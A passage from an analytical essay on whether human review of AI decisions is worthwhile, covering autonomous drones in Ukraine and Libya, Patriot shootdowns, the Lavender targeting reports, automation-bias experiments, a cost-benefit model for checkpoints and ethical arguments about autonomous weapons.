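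Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation that broke the story, lists the evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Drones of this type, the Molniya, had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Each contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The one in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could examine its code and stored images of the terrain. They said the code showed which types of object the drone would attack.

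The missing antennas and the radio silence are strong evidence that nobody was steering. They don't show that the software chose the target, because a drone can also fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch. The conclusion that the software chose it depends on the code, which Ukrainian experts examined but outsiders have not published. New York Times reporters saw the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from their photographs that it made them. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

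If the investigators are right, the software had little to decide. Digi24's *În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul* reports that Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist in Kharkiv, described the drone as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to pursue certain objects. A pilot with a working video link might have steered round the building, or seen people and turned away. But someone had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and a person willing to make that decision might not have stopped the drone.

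Such attacks seem to have become common since then. In October Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Ukrainian forces were detecting dozens of Molniyas a day around Zaporizhzhia that could navigate by landmarks and carry out tasks without constant contact with an operator, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. His statement comes from one side in the war and gives no figure for how many of the drones chose a target. Rob Lee, an American analyst, also says Russia is using AI-equipped Molniyas against Zaporizhzhia, and larger Geran drones with AI against Kyiv. Automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, he says in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

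Many reports of autonomous drone attacks are hard to interpret because "autonomous" can refer to navigation alone. Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December, for example. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but this doesn't establish that the drones over Kyiv selected their own targets. The Russian arms maker Kalashnikov says that the guidance system of its new Kub-10ME drone helps to identify targets and can direct the drone at moving ones. UA.News' *The Russians have begun using a new Kub-10ME kamikaze drone* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed the drone's stated capabilities.

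Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July that its forces, too, were testing systems that select targets independently, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul* reports that the founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, claims its software can hunt for fixed objects such as oil tanks and hit them without human control. Ukraine may also have been first to kill people this way. Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, an article for the Swiss news site Watson, reports that a Ukrainian unit killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry with autonomous drones in a "test" two years earlier.

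These weapons are still far from replacing a pilot. Early in 2026 a captain who introduces new technology to a Ukrainian brigade told the New York Times that nobody had yet built a durable, flexible weapon that could recognise, rank and pursue different kinds of target on its own. The Zaporizhzhia drone had a much easier task, recognising a propane tank near a known petrol station. Distance makes the task harder. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could lead a drone to threaten friendly forces or civilians. He expects operators to keep guiding drones to the right area, even where the drones then search it alone.

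### Libya, 2020

Many people had heard of a drone killing without human approval long before Zaporizhzhia. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described how forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued fighters loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander, the year before. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel said such weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

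The panel did not establish that a drone had killed people without orders, though some news outlets reported this as the first time that had happened. It mentioned the Kargu-2 alongside remotely piloted aircraft and other munitions, but identified no particular strike in which the drone chose its own target and no particular death from one. Wreckage can show that a Kargu-2 was in Libya, but not which mode it was in when it attacked.

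STM's chief executive said afterwards that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, but the company had advertised the drone's autonomous capabilities, so this statement doesn't settle the matter either. The panel's report is good evidence that a weapon capable of such attacks had reached a battlefield. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia goes further because it concerns a particular strike and includes an examination of the software.

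### Jamming, speed and numbers

Michael Carey, the president of the American Society for AI, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that human approval of every attack is "effectively dead". Such approval requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and he believes the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. He is right about these pressures, but his conclusion goes too far. Zhluktenko says the systems now in the field still largely keep a human in the loop, and human-piloted drones were causing most of the casualties when the New York Times reported on the Bumblebee.

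If a drone needs a person's approval just before impact, the enemy can stop the attack simply by jamming its link. With terminal guidance, the crew approves the attack earlier, while they can still see the target, and the drone can finish it without the link. Some drones instead trail a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy can't jam. Carey accepts that people can still control these drones to the end, though the cable adds weight and limits their range.

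The link can also depend on a supplier. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed, according to Kryzhanivska. This risk gives armies another reason to build weapons that work without a link.

As armies use more drones, they need more people to control them. Ukraine allocated about 30 billion euros to buy 9 million drones in 2026. Its Unmanned Systems Forces flew 435,700 strike missions between September and November, according to their commander's count in UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). That is about 4,800 a day. The figure suggests how many attacks an army can carry out while most drones still need pilots, and it doesn't prove that human approval has become impossible.

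Stepping in is harder when one person supervises many drones, as Ukraine hopes to do because its army is smaller than Russia's. If 20 drones each find a target at about the same time and a careful check takes 30 seconds, the last drone waits ten minutes. By then its target may have driven away or its battery may be flat. Waymo's cars had a similar queue during the San Francisco power cut, but they could wait on the ground. The operator will be tempted to approve targets faster than anyone can judge them, which Carey calls "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature".

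Some attacks also leave very little time for a person to step in, however many operators there are. Deveraux treats defence against incoming missiles as a generally accepted case for letting a machine respond, because anyone who waits too long may be killed. Armies have let machines do this for decades, and it has sometimes gone badly wrong.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches missiles to intercept them. Its crew can fire the missiles themselves or supervise while the system fires automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

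On 23 March a battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as a radar-homing missile. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. It also found that their training had focused on recognising general threats and taught them too little about false alarms.

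On 2 April another Patriot battery classified a US Navy Hornet as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre explains that after the first accident Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made them ready. When the false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired at once.

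While the launchers were on standby, they could not fire until a person made them ready. The order to make them ready meant that the system would fire unless the crew stopped it, and they had no time to do so. The officer seems to have meant only to prepare for a decision. An order like this can remove a human checkpoint while everyone involved believes it is still there.

In the Tornado's case the crew did have to act, but in practice their role was little stronger than a veto. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Those procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very rare classification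 error was likely to occur.

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, argues that automation has reduced operators to a minor role that is almost impossible to perform. They have seconds to judge a classification without seeing what it is based on. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the American advocacy group ARI, claims more broadly that supervision by veto "collapses under realistic operational conditions", citing short decision times and people's tendency to trust the machine. Two accidents are not enough to establish such a general rule, and a crew that hesitates over a real missile may be killed. But the British inquiry suggests that a short delay would have saved the Tornado, so a crew needs to know when it has time to wait.

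### Lavender

A machine can also choose the targets while people carry out the attacks. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had done this in Gaza with a system called Lavender. His account relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender analysed surveillance data on Gaza's residents, scored how likely each was to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

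The officers said the army authorised wide use of these lists a few weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate. From then on, some officers spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women. Other software alerted the army when a man on the list entered his family home, and pilots then bombed the house.

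This formally counts as human approval, but if the officers' account is accurate, it could catch only the most obvious errors. An error rate of 10% over 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, and most of them would pass a check on whether they were men. That rate also doesn't include the people who lived with the targets. The officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. More careful identification of targets would not have saved those civilians, because commanders had already decided to accept their deaths.

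The army rejected much of this. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules. That requirement could exist even if officers spent only 20 seconds on each target. Records of how long they took would help settle the dispute, but the army has not released them.

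Later investigations have added details without resolving that question. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud storage and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after an internal review supported parts of a Guardian report on mass surveillance of Palestinian phone calls. The review did not establish how the army selected its targets. Biesecker, Mednick and Burke (2025) of the Associated Press found that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI rose sharply after October 2023, partly to transcribe and translate intercepted messages. The military told the agency that analysts use AI to help identify targets and then examine them independently with senior officers.

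One of the agency's sources, an Israeli intelligence officer, described how an error could get past such an examination. The Arabic word for the grip of a rocket launcher is also a word for "payment", and translation software had confused the two meanings. The person checking the translation missed the mistake, which could have put people discussing payments on a target list. The officer noticed it only because he happened to be there.

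## Do people catch the machine's errors, and when is the delay worth it?

People who review an AI system's decisions may approve wrong ones because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They may also block right ones because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is reliable. Researchers have measured both, and the results depend heavily on whether reviewers know the task and can see the evidence for themselves. The errors reviewers catch must also justify the delay. A reviewer who misses half the errors may still be worth a one-minute delay if each error would kill someone.

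In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator rather than remove them. Engineers usually left the operator to handle whatever the machine could not, which tends to be the hardest part of the job. Meanwhile, the operator's skills fade because the machine does the rest.

### Random advice about whether to kill

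*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) put people in charge of a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight greyscale pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for 650 milliseconds. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, received a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children, but did not tell them that the robot's opinions were random.

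| | Experiment 1 (135 people, with a robot in the room or on a screen) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer was right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer was right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Most people changed their answer when the robot disagreed, even though it had told them it could be wrong. Those who changed had been less sure of their first answer (about 49 out of 100 in the first experiment, compared with 66 for those who didn't change). The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed 65% of the disputed answers when the machine only displayed its verdict in a text box, and 68% when it was an animated humanoid.

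The participants had some reason to defer. Those in the second experiment rated the robot better at the task than themselves. They could not look at the symbol again, and nobody told them after each round who had been right, so they had no way to discover that the robot was useless. They were also students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting. The experiments are good evidence that people who can't check a machine will often defer to it, but weaker evidence of how a reviewer with time and a second source of information would behave.

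They also leave open whether people would have deferred just as readily to another person. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aeroplane belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

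People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That is much lower than the figures from the drone simulation, but it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. The adviser disagreed in half the rounds, and if nearly all the changes came in those, people changed their answers in up to 46% of them. People changed their answers more often for a well-tested human analyst than for a well-tested algorithm, but more often for an algorithm still in testing than for an analyst still in training. Much of people's apparent trust in machines may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

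Knowing a little about AI made people more likely to follow its advice. Among those who received AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners. But their measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it measures how much people relied on the advice and only indirectly how often the advice misled them.

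### Trained reviewers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where a careful person could verify the answer, these members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. The cadets did so less than half as often, according to Defense One (2026). The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the members of the public hardly distinguished between the two.

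Kahn and her co-authors suggest that military education helped, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77% of the aeroplanes correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, and people who can identify an aeroplane themselves have less need for advice. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI tools became much more familiar in between.

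A 2026 Carnegie Endowment article describes a study that its author conducted with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa, in which people were asked whether to approve military strikes. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information, and the researchers found no automation bias, the deference to machines that others had predicted. The author warns against reading too much into a single study. Reluctance to approve strikes also doesn't show that people can spot the AI's errors, because a reviewer who rejects more strikes of every kind will stop some good ones as well as some bad ones.

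Advice can shift moral judgements as well as identifications. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 48% changed their choice, and the robot was almost exactly as persuasive as the person. Nearly all of those cadets changed their choice again when the adviser recommended the opposite. The dilemma had no correct answer. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

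Medicine offers a harder test, because doctors review images as part of their ordinary work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

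In another study of medical images, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave an initial diagnosis before they saw the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 points among students. Committing to an answer first may have protected them, but it did not protect the people in the drone simulation, who also answered before the robot did. Participants in the medical study could also look at the image again, which probably helped.

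These results only partly support a pattern in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). The survey lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that did not find automation bias all tested specialists on their usual kind of work. Dratsch's radiologists were also specialists doing familiar work, yet even the most experienced of them followed many wrong suggestions, so expertise seems to reduce automation bias without removing it.

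Adding a second reviewer may help less than it seems. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes an experiment in which some flight crews received automated cues and others used a paper checklist. Crews given wrong automated cues followed them more often and talked to each other less before acting, so they lost some of the discussion that would normally catch a mistake.

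Warning people that AI can be wrong has had mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, researchers told two groups that AI advice can reduce human error, but told only one of them that AI can also be biased and wrong. They report that the warning made people less likely to adopt the AI's errors. Yet most people in the drone simulation followed the robot even though it said it could be wrong. A general warning gives reviewers a reason to doubt the AI's verdicts but doesn't help them identify which ones are wrong.

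### People and AI compared with AI alone

A designer who already has an accurate machine needs to know whether adding a human reviewer improves the results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured each difference with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by how widely individual scores vary. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

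People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The average hides a sharp split:

- When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46.
- When the AI alone was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54.

In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does at a checkpoint.

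In one task from the same experiment, an AI that spotted fake hotel reviews was right 73% of the time, and people working alone were right 55% of the time. People who saw the AI's verdict before deciding were right 69% of the time, so for every 100 reviews they overruled the AI four more times when it was right than when it was wrong. In another task, classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

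If they are right, a human checkpoint may become harmful as a machine gets better. Reviewers help most while they are better than the machine, but many companies hand over decisions because the machine has become better than people. Still, a reviewer who is worse on average could help if she knew something the machine did not, such as that a road had closed that morning.

The experiments in that analysis date from before July 2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI, which produces text and images. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is based on 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone.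 People checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

The two analyses have different findings on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, telling people why the AI had reached its verdict made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more on their solo performance when they received an explanation. Both analyses offer some support for giving the machine and the person the parts of the work each does better. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the work this way in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. The 2026 result is statistically significant but still exploratory.

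### Does a human checkpoint excuse a bad system?

Many governments allow officials to use algorithms for serious decisions as long as a person has the final say. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies, including laws, bills and official guidance. He found that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively but rarely offer evidence that they can. He argues that most research contradicts this assumption, and that requiring human oversight therefore makes flawed algorithms look safe.

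Some of his evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so they may add their own bias when they overrule a machine.

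Green's main example of the false reassurance is a 2016 case in Wisconsin. The state's supreme court worried that COMPAS, a program that scores how likely an offender is to reoffend, might be biased and inaccurate. It still let judges consult COMPAS in sentencing if they saw a list of warnings and used their own discretion. Green replies that if the program is too unreliable to use without a judge, there is little evidence that adding one makes it safe. He also describes how Austria's employment service praises its algorithm's precision but calls the algorithm just a second opinion when critics object.

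He would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review the explanation before the agency could use the algorithm. He does not want to remove the people and leave the algorithms to decide.

Green's general claim about people's abilities is open to challenge. He cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The West Point cadets and the people who classified birds also did well. These cases support his demand for evidence about each checkpoint, but they weaken the assumption that reviewers will fail. His evidence about judges is also ambiguous, because a judge may have to consider things that a risk score leaves out. Judges' different treatment of Black and white defendants with the same score is much harder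 to defend.

He also argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, they should improve it or stop using it. This is persuasive when the algorithm is wrong in a third of cases, but less so when it is wrong once in 50 decisions, nobody knows how to fix the remaining errors, and a person might catch some of them.

It is also hard to show that oversight rules cause governments to adopt bad algorithms. The Wisconsin judges relied on human discretion to justify the use of COMPAS, which supports Green's argument. But some officials might adopt the same algorithm without an oversight rule, and the people it affects would then have even less protection.

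### When a checkpoint pays

A simple calculation shows when an imperfect reviewer is worth having. It uses six quantities:

- p is the chance that a decision the machine issues is wrong.
- d is the chance that the reviewer stops a wrong decision.
- f is the chance that the reviewer stops a right one.
- H is the harm of carrying out a wrong decision.
- B is the loss from blocking a right one.
- C is the average cost of delay per decision, to which a designer can add the reviewer's wages.

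Without a checkpoint, the expected loss per decision is p·H. With one, wrong decisions still get through at a rate of p·(1 − d), the reviewer blocks some right decisions, and every decision has to wait. The expected loss is then p·(1 − d)·H + (1 − p)·f·B + C. The checkpoint pays when this is smaller than p·H, which simplifies to:

**p·d·H > (1 − p)·f·B + C**

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is what she costs.

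Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine is wrong in 2% of decisions (p = 0.02) and that a wrong act does 100 units of harm (H = 100). The reviewer blocks 5% of right decisions (f = 0.05), losing 5 units each time (B = 5), and the delay loses another 0.2 units per decision (C = 0.2). Together, these losses average 0.98 × 0.05 × 5 + 0.2 = 0.445 units per decision. If the reviewer catches half of the errors (d = 0.5), she prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1.0 unit of harm per decision, so the checkpoint is worthwhile. If she catches only a tenth of them, she prevents 0.2 units, and the checkpoint does more harm than good. It breaks even when d is about 0.22.

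The same invented costs give these results for every 1,000 decisions:

| Machine's error rate | Errors the reviewer stops | Harm prevented | Loss from blocked right decisions | Cost of delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 of 20 | 1,000 | 245 | 200 | +555 |
| 2% | 2 of 20 | 200 | 245 | 200 | −245 |
| 1% | 5 of 10 | 500 | 248 | 200 | +52 |
| 0.4% | 4 of 4 | 400 | 249 | 200 | −49 |

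In the top row, the reviewer blocks 49 right decisions to catch ten wrong ones, but the checkpoint is still worthwhile because the wrong ones are so harmful. When the machine's error rate halves, almost all the benefit disappears. At an error rate of 0.4%, even a reviewer who catches every error does more harm than she prevents.

A reviewer therefore has to get better as the machine improves, but may get worse instead. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently very accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 500 right decisions in a row has little reason to expect the next to be wrong. A designer who measures d on an early version of the machine may overestimate how well people will review a later one.

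Blocking right decisions can matter as much as missing wrong ones. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment gave the right rating for 45.5% of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion, twice the break-even rate for d in the worked example. But they also departed from about 18% of the right suggestions. With those rates and the example's invented figures, the reviewer prevents 0.91 units of harm per decision but adds 1.07, so the checkpoint isn't worthwhile. This is only an illustration, since some of those departures may have been trivial, and 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the experiment were wrong, compared with 2% in the example.

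A designer can often do better by sending only doubtful cases to a person. Suppose the software in the worked example flags the 100 decisions in every 1,000 that it is least confident about, and these include 12 of the 20 errors. A reviewer who catches half of those errors prevents 600 units of harm, blocks about four right decisions and delays only 100 decisions. The net gain is 558 units, slightly more than from reviewing everything, with a tenth of the work. Robotaxis use remote assistants in roughly this way. The method fails when the software is confident but wrong, which can happen when it misclassifies a pedestrian or an aircraft.

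### Braking, waiting and firing

Emergency braking is the clearest case against a checkpoint. The car may hit the pedestrian before a person can respond, so the harm from delay (C) is very high when the decision to brake is right. The reviewer's chance of stopping a wrong decision (d) is also close to zero, because she has no time to judge what the software has detected. Uber's one-second pause in Tempe delayed braking without giving the operator enough time to review the decision.

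When a car has stopped behind a lorry, waiting does little harm, but driving on could kill someone the software has missed. A remote assistant with a clear picture of the street may well notice that person, so the checkpoint is worth the delay as long as assistants answer quickly. But a designer who calculates C from a normal day will underestimate it for an event like the San Francisco power cut, when many cars need help at once.

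Whether a crew should delay firing at an apparent missile depends on how many real missiles there are. Blocking a right decision to fire could kill everyone at the base, so B is enormous. But the chance that a decision to fire is wrong depends on what is in the sky as well as on the machine. Suppose an air defence system mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. If 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles pass within range, roughly the totals for Iraq in 2003, the system raises about four false alarms and nine true ones, so about 30% of its decisions to fire are wrong. If 400 missiles arrive instead, about 1% are wrong. A crew that should let the system fire at once when there are 400 missiles may have good reason to wait when there are nine, as long as there is still time to intercept.

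The case for a checkpoint is strongest when a strike is planned hours ahead. Delay does little harm, a mistake may kill a family, and a commander who wrongly calls off the strike can often order it again. Reviewers also have time to compare the machine's output with other evidence, such as a second camera or someone who knows the building. But they have to use that time, and according to the Israeli officers' account of Lavender, some reviewers barely did, though Kahn and colleagues think reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. A second check shortly before the strike could also catch changes since the first, such as the arrival of civilians.

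### Limits of the calculation

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a similar calculation for tasks such as noticing that a machine has broken down. It uses the chance of a failure, how often the person and the automation each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions. The designer can then give the task to whichever has the better expected result.

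Their calculation compares a person with automation, whereas a checkpoint uses both, so a person's overall accuracy is not enough to predict how useful she will be as a reviewer. Suppose the machine and the reviewer are each right 95% of the time. If both fail in fog because they rely on the same camera, she may approve nearly all the machine's errors, but she may catch most of them if she has a second camera that sees through fog.

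So a designer has to measure d on errors the machine really makes. Easy mistakes planted in a test could make reviewers look much better than they are. A test in which a third of the decisions are wrong could also keep reviewers more alert than a job in which errors are rare. A company could instead collect real errors that came to light later and mix them into a reviewer's ordinary work without telling her which they are. Even this would miss errors that nobody discovered, which may be the hardest to catch.

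The calculation also assumes that a reviewer can only stop decisions, but she may also cause a harmful one, as happened with the Waymo car and the school bus. A designer would have to subtract the expected harm of such interventions from the benefit of review. For a veto, the chance of stopping a wrong decision also depends on whether the reviewer notices it in time.

Finally, the calculation considers only whether people catch errors, so it counts an officer's refusal on moral grounds to order a lawful strike as a drawback of human review.

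## Is something lost when no person decides, even if the machine is accurate?

Suppose engineers build a drone that picks the wrong target less often than any soldier would. Human review might then catch too few errors to be worth the delay. Many people would still refuse to let the drone decide whom to kill. Some object that nobody could fairly be held responsible for its mistakes. Others say that moral judgement can't be written down as rules, that a machine can't act for the right reasons, or that being killed by an algorithm violates a person's dignity. These objections would apply even to a drone that never misidentified anyone. Driverless cars sometimes kill people too, so anyone who raises these objections has to say whether they also apply to cars.

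### Ronald Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who helps to develop autonomous weapons, argues that armies may use them once they follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do. Suppose a car speeds towards a roadblock at night. A frightened soldier may shoot before he knows whether the driver is a bomber or a father taking his child to hospital. Engineers could build a robot that holds its fire until the threat is certain, because only the robot is at risk. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, to combine information from more sources, and to be free of the anger and mental biases that lead soldiers to kill civilians. Sparrow explains in *Robots and respect* (2016) that Arkin supports the comparison with evidence of how American soldiers in Iraq thought and behaved.

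John Danaher's blog post *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) uses invented numbers to compare a soldier with a machine. The soldier has sound moral judgement but slow reactions, and picks the wrong target 20% of the time. The machine has no moral judgement, but picks the wrong target only 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, the machine would make 15 fewer mistakes. Anyone who insists on using the soldier even when the machine is more accurate has to accept extra mistakes of this kind.

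Sparrow thinks Arkin has chosen the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters can't defend himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Any soldier could refrain from attacking civilians deliberately or carelessly, so we can reasonably demand that all of them do. A commander who sends out a machine she expects to break the rules occasionally can defend this only if nothing matters except the number of dead civilians.

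This reply is strong when soldiers kill deliberately or carelessly, but weaker when they make honest mistakes, such as taking a folded umbrella for a rifle in bad light. Armies send soldiers to fight knowing that even careful ones will make some of these mistakes. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) argues that because autonomous weapons inherit their goals from people, they can malfunction or make mistakes but cannot commit war crimes. If so, their errors are more like a soldier's honest mistakes than his crimes, and making fewer of them counts in their favour.

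Accuracy also depends on where the weapon is used. Sparrow accepts that machines might distinguish targets more reliably than people when attacking submarines, aircraft or tanks in a defined area, where there are few civilians and the targets have distinctive shapes and radar signatures. In 2016 he did not expect machines to do so against insurgents in a city in the foreseeable future. So at least in some kinds of fighting, an army may have to choose between a more accurate machine and a human.

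### Can anyone write moral judgement down as rules?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted objections to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not remove. In 2015 they published one about rules, which Danaher reconstructs on Philosophical Disquisitions roughly like this:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles.
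2. Nobody can do that.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

To conclude that armies should not use autonomous weapons, people who make this argument also need to assume that whoever decides to kill in war must be capable of moral judgement.

They support the second premise partly with an argument by John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. A rule that lets a drone attack anyone with a rifle fails in places where men carry rifles as a matter of honour. An exception for those places fails when some of the men join the fighting. If McDowell is right, a programmer could keep adding exceptions without ever completing the list.

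Proportionality may be the hardest rule to write. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose a drone finds an ammunition lorry parked outside a bakery with four people inside. If the ammunition is on its way to guns that are about to shell a town, waiting could cost more lives than attacking. If the front is quiet and the lorry will soon be on an empty road, it would be wrong to attack now. The drone's camera shows the same picture in both cases. Sparrow pointed out that whether an attack is proportionate depends on how much it would achieve, whether there is another way to achieve it, what happens if the attacker waits, and whether another chance will come. He found it hard to imagine a computer making such judgements without human-level intelligence.

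Dombrovszki (2021) is more hopeful in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* because he regards proportionality as a computational task. A computer may well predict better than an officer how many people a blast would kill, but no prediction determines how many deaths would be excessive.

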